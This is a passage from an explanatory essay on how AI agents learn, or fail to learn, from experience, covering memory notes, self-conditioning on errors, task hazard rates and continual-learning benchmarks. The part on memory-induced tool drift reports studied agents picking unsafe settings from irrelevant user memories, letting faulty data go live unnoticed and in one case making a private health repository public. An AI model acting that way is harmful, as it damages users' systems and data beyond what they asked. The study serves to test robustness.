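The *developer* corrects an agent when somebody at the company notices a pattern in the complaints and rewrites the agent's instructions or trains a new version. Every copy of the agent improves at once, including copies that serve customers who never complained. An employer can send out a new procedure too, but each employee has to learn it separately.

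When a developer corrects a mistake in an AI system, the new version no longer makes it, although no copy of that version has any memory of making it. This partly answers the argument that AI systems need memory to learn from their mistakes.

This route works best for mistakes that many users share, because the developer is unlikely to hear about one accountant's financial year. Bad corrections also spread as widely as good ones. If the airline told its agent always to read dates with the day first, American customers would start getting the wrong flights.

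### Patel and the saxophone

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel wrote for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which he found impressive, but complained that they didn't improve across attempts. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what he and the audience liked, whereas with a model he could only keep rewriting the instructions.

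To show why instructions aren't enough, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each pupil only one attempt. When the first pupil makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having practised. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for the pupil after him. Patel argues that nobody will learn the saxophone from these notes, however good they become.

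The example is a little unfair to models, because each new pupil is a beginner, while a model starts each session with everything it learned in training. A closer comparison would be a professional saxophonist who joins a different band every night and plays from written parts. Written notes can give the player the key and the order of the songs. They help less with how the band likes a ballad to sound, and most of Patel's difficulties with essays and video clips are of that kind.

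In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought Patel had dismissed reinforcement learning too quickly. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that developers could train a model on the same signals. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought that something other than learning usually held models back. When programming without supervision, for instance, they failed to match what a person could do in three hours, typically because they were poor agents or got confused.

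In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected the value of AI to jump when that happened, because copies of a model could pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. Corrections would then be as detailed and personal as those made across attempts, and reach as widely as those made by the developer.

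By November 2026, Patel expected much faster AI progress than he had before. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeated his complaint that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He wrote that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor."

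The two positions fit together because Patel expects AI research to be automated early. Like mathematics, it offers many results that a computer can check. He thinks automated research could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and so produce systems that have general abilities, as people do. If he is right, by correcting models, developers will teach them to learn on the job.

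### Errors that leave a trace

Patel assumes that practice improves performance. But practice that includes mistakes can make people with amnesia perform worse, because they tend to repeat their own wrong guesses.

In 1994, the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson tested a method called *errorless learning*, in which the teacher stops the learner from guessing. *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, by Page, Wilson and colleagues, reports that all 16 people with amnesia in the 1994 study learned better this way.

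In the first of these, 23 people with memory impairments each learned two lists of 12 words. For one list, the tester would say, for example, that she was thinking of a five-letter word beginning with WA. The participant guessed up to three times, perhaps "water" and "waste", before hearing the answer and writing it down. For the other list, the tester would say, for example, that the word began with BL and was "blind", and the participant wrote it down without guessing. After going through each list three times, both those with moderate impairments and those with severe ones remembered more of the words they had learned without guessing.

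The usual explanation is priming, which amnesia leaves largely intact. Saying "water" makes the word come to mind more easily the next time the person sees WA. A healthy person also recalls that "water" was wrong. Someone with severe amnesia doesn't, so the wrong guess competes with the right answer, and saying it again strengthens it. Participants were quite good at recognising the words they had learned, but did worse when the test included their own earlier mistakes. The severely impaired group had almost no memory of where a word had come from.

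In 1998, Hunkin and colleagues proposed instead that errorless learning helps whatever conscious memory the patients have left. In their study, errorless learning improved recall but not performance on a priming test, in which patients completed a word from some of its letters. Page and colleagues found a flaw in that test. A patient might have guessed "arches" and "arrows" before learning that the word was "artist". The later test showed – – T – S –, which fits "artist" but neither of the wrong guesses, so those guesses could not interfere. The objection seems sound, and it leaves priming as the better explanation.

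Errorless learning isn't the best method for everyone. *Functional network activity during errorless and trial‐and‐error color‐name association learning* mentions reports that trial and error has stronger and longer-lasting effects in people in their twenties, and even in people with early dementia. Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022), in *Memory rehabilitation*, write that methods like errorless learning help patients with the material they have practised but with little else.

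Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that language models often fall into this trap, even though their context contains an exact record of their earlier answers. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

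Models might do worse on later turns because the text has become long, or because it contains their own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted the answer as correct if the model added the latest number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

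When all the invented answers were correct, the largest models were almost perfect on turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. Greater size had largely solved the problem of length, but not this one. They attribute the effect to training, which teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, so a page of bad arithmetic leads to more errors.

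Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers, which weakens the tendency to merely continue the text. Another is that they worked out each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the software had deleted the reasoning from previous turns.

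Deleting the earlier history also helped models without reasoning, whereas telling them to check their answers helped only partly. This gives some support for starting a new session, which removes the old errors along with everything else.

The arithmetic task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including web shopping and GAIA. Their main evidence that reasoning eliminates it comes from a single family of models. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the problem may be much smaller in current products, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

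After a mistake, a patient with amnesia and an AI model both retain the wrong answer with nothing to mark it as wrong. But the patient repeats that particular wrong word, while the model makes new mistakes of the same general kind. A therapist has to prevent the error because nobody can remove its trace from the patient's brain, whereas software can delete an error from a model's context or add a note that it was wrong. The model can use that note for as long as it stays in the context, but a patient with severe amnesia would soon forget being corrected.

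### How the risk of failure changes during a task

The best-known analyses of longer tasks suggest that an agent's risk of failing stays level or falls as a task goes on. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, that risk should rise.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest model in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and measured each task's length by how long it took people. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of this human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

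S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord compares it to the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and, because success on Monday doesn't improve its chances on Tuesday, a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

One would expect a constant rate if a task consisted of many steps and a mistake on any of them ruined the whole task. Sinha and colleagues calculate that an agent that gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes a large difference to long tasks.

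Ord's model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as T, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The 80% length is about a quarter of the 50% length, which is within the margin of error of the predicted third.

A constant failure rate fitted people's results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they should have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that METR had combined results from people of different abilities, so the results on long tasks may mainly reflect the most capable people.

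In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which adds a *shape parameter*, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the same as Ord's original model. When k is above 1, the risk of failure rises over time, as it does for an ageing machine. When k is below 1, the risk falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in each later minute. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which means that each time the elapsed time doubles, the risk per minute falls by about 24% for the agents and 35% for people.

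The table applies the formula to three workers who all succeed at half of one-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low k therefore means more success on long tasks but less on short ones. Ord notes that k hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower risk of failure at every stage of a task, but the risk fell as the task went on in much the same way as it did for older models.

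Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits the data at least as well. He remains cautious about very high success rates. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and their estimates of the longest task that can be completed with 99% success differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton's curve also gives absurd results at such high success rates. With k at 0.37, people who complete half of one-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks lasting about a twenty-fifth of a second.

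Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. It could do unusually long tasks at a 50% success rate but was only average at 80%, the pattern a low, human-like k would produce. Yet its estimated k was close to that of other models. He suspects there is too little data on any single model. The analysis ends with Opus 4.5, so it doesn't cover the far more capable models released later in 2026.

The risk of failure can seem to fall during a task even if agents never correct their mistakes. METR compared success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, and meets equal numbers of each. It completes 59% of one-hour tasks. If its risk of failure were constant and the same for every task, it would complete 35% of two-hour tasks. It completes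 47%, so the risk seems to fall, but only because easy tasks make up most of its successes. We would expect the gap between people and models if people were better at recovering from mistakes, but it could also have other causes.

### Whether experience helps on later tasks

METR's tasks are separate, so they can't show whether an agent does better on later tasks because of earlier ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Continual Learning Bench* with six sequences of related tasks, including forecasting sales, playing poker and fixing software.

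In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries as the sequence goes on. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of what the agent has learned false.

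The researchers ran each system twice, once with its experience carried forward and once with a reset before every task. The difference between the scores is the *gain*. To compare gains across different kinds of task, they divided by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score with resets) / (maximum score − average score with resets)

Suppose an agent uses 12 of its 15 queries without memory and 9 with it, and its score rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the maximum score is 1, the agent has gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.8. That is a normalised gain of 25%, roughly what the best system achieved.

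A high score alone doesn't show learning, because a strong model may do well from a fresh start. The table therefore gives both the gain and the overall result for seven of the 12 systems. A result of 0% means the system did as well as GPT-5.4 with resets, and 100% is the maximum.

| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% |
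| History, shortened when long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Extracted notes, searched when needed (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% |
| Whole history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Notepad written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| Playbook updated after each task (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Whole history in the context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% |

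All 12 systems did better on average with experience than without it. Asawa and colleagues emphasise that keeping the whole history beat the systems designed to manage memory. The clearest case is the playbook, which gained less than half as much as plain history with the same model and cost over three times as much to run. But Mem0 gained as much as plain history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad gained slightly more than plain history with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error were often several percentage points, so the order of the leading systems could easily change.

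The best system clearly learned on sales forecasting and tracking radio signals, but hardly at all on poker, software or comparing medical studies. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes two failures in which an agent had the information available but didn't use it properly. In the sales task, an agent took its feedback to mean that its forecast was too high and lowered it. It took the next feedback to mean that the new forecast was too low and went back to the first one, when it should have tried something in between. In the medical task, an agent with a notepad came across definitions it needed but dismissed them as belonging to a different study.

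The benchmark has several limitations. Its sequences contain only tens of tasks, so most of the history still fits in the context, which favours keeping all of it. None of the systems tested changed its weights. The researchers included only tasks where earlier experience should help with later ones, so the results don't show how much memory would help in an ordinary job, where today's work may have little to do with yesterday's.

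In *AgentCL* (2026), Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues focus on how tasks relate to one another. They argue that many earlier benchmarks string tasks together with little analysis of how one bears on another, which makes it hard to say what an agent should have learned. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL builds controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and reasoning, and tests whether agents can combine what they learned on different tasks. Shu and colleagues also expect a good learner to avoid interference from irrelevant experience. An agent can fail at this by remembering too much, like the asylum judges whose last decision affected the next.

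*SCLATE* (2026) found evidence that memory helps, but also reason to doubt elaborate memory systems. In one of its tests, every arrangement with memory beat the same agent without it. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in memory lowered its score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Results also varied with the software around the model. With built-in memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 46.0% of tasks in Claude Code and 59.8% in another program, Hermes. The paper attributes the difference to Hermes's tools for managing skills and to a rule that made the agent check its work, so part of the improvement came from better correction within each attempt.

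A model's memory may also become faulty when the model keeps rewriting its notes, according to the title of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026).

### Surgeons and hospital shifts

People remember their mistakes but don't always learn from them. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino examined ten years of records from 71 heart surgeons who were taking up a new technique and used it in more than 6,500 operations. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but they learned more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes.

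KC, Staats and Gino attribute this to how people explain results. A surgeon whose operation goes badly may blame bad luck or a difficult case, and so see no reason to change anything. A colleague's mistakes are easier to see. Surgeons with more past successes were better able to learn from their own failures.

We can't tell from hospital records what the surgeons were thinking, so the explanation is less certain than the pattern. Harvard also revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 over alleged data manipulation in other studies, which Gino denies. If the pattern is right, the surgeons had the evidence and did not act on it, much like the agent that dismissed the medical definitions.

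Hospitals also have to manage without shared memory several times a day, when shifts change. The doctor who has watched a patient since morning goes home, and the doctor who takes over has the same training but saw none of the day's events. The new doctor is in much the same position as the nurse who remembers no patient.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a way for doctors to pass on what they know about a patient. They trained junior doctors on the children's wards of nine hospitals to hand over each patient in a fixed order. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

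Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30%, while other harm hardly changed. The handovers took about as long as before. The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group, so other improvements may account for some of the drop. Only six of the nine hospitals saw a clear reduction in errors.

Still, the study is good evidence that a well-organised message can make up for some missing memory. Patel's saxophone teacher fails because her notes have to convey a skill. The doctor on the next shift already has the skill, needs to learn only what happened that day, and can ask a question before the other doctor leaves.

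## What happens when a fixed model keeps written notes

A language model that reads notes from an earlier session can't ask what they meant, as a doctor taking over a shift could ask a colleague. The model's weights stay the same, so if memory makes it perform worse, the problem is in the notes or in how the model uses them.

### From a remark to a note and back

The accountant's correction can help on Tuesday only if the system has recorded it. Some software saves every message, and some has the model pick out what seems worth keeping. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems in which the model itself chooses when to add, update, delete or look up a note, and developers train these choices by reinforcement learning. Recording fails when the model overlooks something useful. It is more likely to miss that the financial year starts in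 April when this fact is in the middle of a forwarded email than when someone states it plainly.

As notes pile up, the model summarises them, merging duplicates and replacing detailed entries with shorter, more general ones. This can drop the condition that made a note true. "The accountant's own company starts its year in April" might become "The user's first quarter is April to June", which is wrong when the accountant does the books of a client whose year starts in January. The next summary starts from the shortened version, so the condition is lost unless the system kept the original. Lam and colleagues call this gradual distortion *semantic drift*.

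On Tuesday the system has to retrieve the note. Many systems turn each note and each question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. Others look for shared words. Both methods find notes that resemble the question, which aren't always the relevant ones. A question about travel costs doesn't much resemble a note about financial years, so the search may miss that note even though the answer depends on it. It may also return notes that closely resemble the question but have no bearing on it.

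Finally, the software puts the selected notes into the context, where the model may ignore them or take them too far.

### Remembering a fact and acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested memory and the use of memory on the same facts, to find out whether systems fail to remember or fail to use what they remember. They took 1,000 preferences and personal details of 50 invented users and placed each one in a long chat history in three ways. In one version, for example, a user with a pollen allergy simply mentions getting hay fever every spring. In another, the user asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and proposes meeting at a tea house instead of the park. In the third, the user talks about watery eyes at an outdoor festival and asks about non-drowsy tablets, without using the word "allergy".

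The researchers then asked each of 16 systems directly whether the user had seasonal allergies. In a separate session, they asked each system to plan a spring picnic. The table gives the share of facts that five of the systems recalled when asked directly.

| What the system had | Model | Stated outright | Mentioned in passing | Left to be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% |
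| Whole history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% |
| Whole history in the context | GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Passages found by shared words | GPT-4o-mini | 86.7% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Extracted notes (Mem0) | GPT-4o-mini | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% |

Gemini and Claude were given the full history, so neither recording nor retrieval could have lost anything. They still missed about half the facts that users had mentioned in passing. The difficulty is recognising that a detail in somebody's email is also a fact about the user. Facts that users only hinted at were easier to recognise, probably because the whole conversation centred on them.

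Extracted notes helped GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, act on more of what it could recall. Given the whole history, about 30,000 tokens, it acted on 16.3% of the facts it could recall. With Mem0, which reduced each history to short statements that a weak model could find and use, it acted on 54.6%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on only about two-thirds of the facts it recalled. Systems did worst with facts about health and therapy, where a lapse can do the most harm. Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that notes a peanut allergy while polishing an email but later recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

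The test may be slightly too strict. An answer passed only if it reflected the fact better than the same model's answer without memory, so a model that would have suggested an indoor picnic anyway got no credit. But this can't explain most of the gap, because an answer written without knowing about an allergy would rarely allow for it.

### How a true note can distort an unrelated action

Models also apply notes where they don't belong. Suppose an assistant has correctly noted that a user likes to skim novels. At work, the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue into a live online shop. The software tool for this job can run either a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check of the data. A large merge needs the comprehensive check, but the assistant chooses the quick one because of the note about novels, and faulty entries go live. The user never asked for haste at work and probably won't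 see which check the assistant chose.

The example is one of 105 scenarios that Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built for *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, in seven fields including healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario had five or six memories from the user's private life that showed one trait, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. A matching set of memories described equally ordinary events that showed no such trait. The researchers counted how many of the important settings changed from the model's usual choice to a worse one.

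For the eight models tested, this *degradation rate* was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with memories that showed a trait. This is a failure of robustness, because a person's taste in novels should not affect a catalogue.

Some of the effect came from shared words, more so in some models than in others. For example, a memory about reading "quickly" may make the model more likely to choose a setting called "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that they no longer shared any terms with the task, the effect remained at 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

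Llama 3.3 70B also appears to have treated a description of the user as an instruction. The private memories shifted the model's activations in the same direction as an explicit order to be impatient or thrifty. When Dabas and colleagues pushed the activations back the other way, the correct setting returned in 49 of 66 cases.

Summarising can make this mistake harder to avoid. The effect persisted when three memory programs, including Mem0, stored and retrieved the memories. These programs often removed the personal context and saved the preference as a general rule. A model that receives "prefers speed" in place of a remark about novels has no information linking the preference to novels.

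Dabas and colleagues designed the scenarios to be a worst case. An AI system revised each one over several attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the figures don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Those scenarios used invented tools, but the researchers also produced drift with copies of real tools. They scanned 6,062 real tools, flagged 10% as vulnerable, and ran the same kind of stress test on copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. Drift occurred in 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a private repository of health-related code public.

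### Nineteen puzzles and ten rounds of notes

The notes about allergies and novels were accurate. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Dylan Zhang and colleagues tested whether notes stay accurate when a model keeps revising them.

Their main experiments used puzzles made of coloured grids. The model sees several grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and writes a short program that applies it to new grids. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape or to erase everything outside a frame. The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes, then gave it the correct solutions and had it write general lessons for later use.

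In the *one-pass* condition, the model saw all the solutions together and wrote its lessons once. In the *streaming* condition, it saw one solution at a time, revised its notes after each, and went through the whole set ten times. GPT-5.4 then tried the same 19 puzzles again with its notes in the context. It still solved at least 18 with the one-pass notes, but only ten (52.6%) with the streaming notes. Every solution it had learned from was correct, and its weights had not changed.

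The starting figure of 100% probably exaggerates the damage. The experiment used only puzzles that the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may well fail the next time. Over ten repeats of the experiment, the model averaged 55.8% with streaming notes and 70.0% with one-pass notes, so writing the lessons in one pass was better but not harmless.

A fairer comparison uses a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved without notes in at least half of ten runs. The model averaged 58.5% on these puzzles without notes, 55.1% after one round of streaming notes, and 38.5% after ten rounds. This 20-percentage-point loss is still serious, though far smaller than the drop from 100% to about 53%.

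Without notes, GPT-5.4 solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs. After one round of notes, it failed 11 of them in all ten runs. Bad luck does not explain this, because a model with an even chance of solving a puzzle would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. The overall average barely moved, so the model must have solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time.

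The notes had therefore made the model more consistent, which fits the case for memory. Like the more consistent of the two refund agents, it had become more dependable on some cases, about two-thirds of the puzzles, and consistently failed the rest. Further rounds took away much of the gain. After ten rounds, it never solved 13 of the puzzles, and its success rate on the other 20 had fallen to about 64%.

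### More experience and stronger models

Notes can also get worse as they draw on more experience. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. With notes distilled from eight examples, it scored 0.64 out of 1. With notes from 128 examples, it scored 0.20, the same as with no notes. Records of the individual purchases showed no such decline as their number grew.

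A single bad entry in an agent's notes can make the agent perform worse. In one set of WebShop notes, an entry encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. The agent succeeded more often after the researchers removed that entry.

A stronger model might keep better notes, especially if it can decide for itself what to write. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models full control of their memory inside OpenCode, a programming agent. The models could inspect, revise or delete any note, and could reason for as long as the software allowed. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

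| Model | Without notes | At its best | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without notes. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points lower than they had started.

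Some of the decline may be chance. Each puzzle is worth two points, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem. On that comparison, one model gained, one stayed level and two lost.

To test whether context length alone could explain the decline, Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant puzzles until the context reached about 790,000 tokens, longer than most novels. Accuracy fell by less than four points. They also tried seven published memory programs, and each one declined from its best score in at least one test. The size of the decline varied. LangMem, for example, lost 21 points on WebShop with GPT-5.4 mini and none with Claude Sonnet 5.

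### How the notes go wrong

One of the three mechanisms Zhang and colleagues propose is that the model groups together experiences that have little in common. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles, of six different kinds, ten times and ended up with a single note: treat the largest shape as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside. The next puzzle only required erasing all the shapes of one colour. Following its note, the model looked for a frame, produced an empty grid, and failed all ten tests. Without the note, the same model wrote an eight-line program that passed all ten.

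GPT-5.4 can tell the six kinds apart if it has enough time. When it could keep individual examples, it eventually collected some of every kind, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples. But when it had to write a lesson at every step, it regularly merged different kinds before it had seen enough of them.

Notes can also lose the conditions under which they apply, as the accountant's shortened note did. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent's lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled it on tasks where it had to clean the object first. In a simulated science laboratory, a memory kept across all 15 tasks collected overgeneralised notes about five times as fast as one that started afresh for each task.

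Notes can also be too narrow. When the model was repeatedly given only one kind of puzzle, its notes came to describe those particular examples. It still solved exact repeats but failed on slight variations. The habits of the amnesic patients E.P. and G.P. were similarly rigid.

The model's abilities were intact in all these cases, since its weights hadn't changed. It missed answers it could have found on its own because it relied on the notes.

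### How people come to trust altered memories

People's memories change too, often without loss of confidence. For *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (2003), Talarico and Rubin asked 54 Duke University students on 12 September 2001 how they had heard about the previous day's terrorist attacks. They also asked about an ordinary event from the same few days, such as a party. Psychologists call a vivid memory of hearing shocking news a *flashbulb memory*, and many had assumed that such memories were unusually accurate.

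The students answered the same questions again after one, six or 32 weeks. Both kinds of memory deteriorated at much the same rate, with fewer details that matched the original account and more that contradicted it. But the students lost confidence in their memories of the ordinary event while remaining as sure as ever about how they had heard of the attacks.

*A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) followed a larger group for much longer. Within about ten days of the attacks, 202 people described how they had heard the news. They described it again after 11 months, three years and ten years. The researchers compared six details in the later accounts, such as how each person first learned of the attacks, with the original account. After 11 months, 63% of the details matched. The figure then changed little and was about 60% after ten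 years.

Average confidence stayed above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 throughout. After ten years it was almost unrelated to consistency, with a correlation of 0.07, so a person's confidence was not a useful guide to whether their story had changed. People were especially poor at remembering their emotions. In an earlier report on the project, *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11* (Cuc, Hirst and colleagues, 2009), they remembered where they had been and who had told them better than how they had felt.

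Once a story had changed, people tended to stick to the new version. Those who gave a different answer after 11 months were more likely to repeat it at three years than to return to their original one. They usually corrected their mistakes about major public facts, such as the number of planes. A documentary could also show them where President Bush had been that morning, though not where they themselves had been. Many people learned his location after the 2004 documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11* showed him hearing the news, and the improvement was greater among those who had seen the film.

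These studies measure consistency, not accuracy, and the first account may have contained errors. Only about a tenth of those who answered the first survey completed all four. Still, the main finding has held up well. Talarico (2024), in *Flashbulb Memory*, concludes that errors are as common in these memories as in ordinary ones, but that these memories last longer, are more vivid and are held with more confidence.

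A model's notes have a similar weakness. "The user's first quarter is April to June" sounds equally certain whether it directly records what the accountant said or is the tenth in a chain of summaries. But a note changes only when something rewrites it, not merely because time passes or a model reads it, and software can keep the original. Hirst and colleagues could detect changes in people's stories only because they had kept the first questionnaires.

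### Keeping the originals

The best-supported remedy is to save a record of each experience rather than rely on summaries alone. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of keeping notes. They ran GPT-5.4 on a sequence of 400 grid puzzles and updated its memory after each one.

| What the system kept | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Notes that the model could rewrite | 43.2% |
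| Notes that it could add to but not change | 50.0% |
| Notes that it could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Notes that it wrote without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The original solutions | 76.6% |

Rewriting old notes hurt accuracy, which rose by about 21 points when the model could only add and delete notes. Hiding the earlier notes while the model wrote new ones also helped, since it could no longer build on its own mistakes. Even then, the model did worse than it did with the original solutions, so it lost some useful information when it first wrote a lesson.

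The figures for the three methods without rewriting have no margins of error, and the methods may rank differently elsewhere. When the model received eight puzzles at a time, hiding the earlier notes no longer gave a clear benefit. Hiding them also left so many duplicates that the notes outgrew the context. Letting the model delete notes helped in both versions of the test.

Records of individual attempts also worked well in other settings. In the simulated household, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with records of earlier attempts. Three systems that turned the same records into lessons reached between 57% and 75%. This agrees with Asawa and colleagues' finding about plain history.

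Notes sometimes work better than full records. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with a playbook of lessons and at most 70% with records. GPT-4o-mini also did better with Mem0's notes than with the full chat history. Full records are probably most useful when they contain worked examples the model can imitate, and short notes when the model needs one fact from a long chat.

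Records also keep growing until they no longer fit in the context. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need summaries. A system can still keep the original records and use the summary as a guide to them, never as a replacement. If the summary turns out to be wrong, the model can write a new one from the originals.

### Summarising less often

If each revision risks adding an error, revising less often should do less harm. In the same sequence of puzzles, GPT-5.4 reached 43.2% when it had to revise its notes after every puzzle, 47.8% after every eight, and 59.0% after every 32. A larger batch also gives the model more examples of each kind to compare, so it is less likely to merge unrelated ones. In the simulated household, sorting the tasks by kind before summarising them also helped.

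This resembles the slow consolidation that McClelland and colleagues describe in the brain. When GPT-5.4 could choose between keeping examples and writing lessons, it kept mostly examples. It generally did better with this choice than when it had to write lessons, and as well as when it could not write any.

The accountant needs a correction made on Monday to be available on Tuesday, not after 31 more conversations. The system can save the correction word for word straight away and summarise it later.

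### Restoring, deleting and doubting notes

*Versioning* means saving dated copies of the memory so an operator can restore an earlier one. None of these experiments tested it directly, but the scores of the four newer models suggest how much it might help. GLM 5.2 solved 44% of the puzzles with the notes it had after 64 updates, and half as many with the notes it had after 400. An operator with a saved copy could have restored the better notes, but would have had to keep testing the model on a fixed set of tasks to notice the decline.

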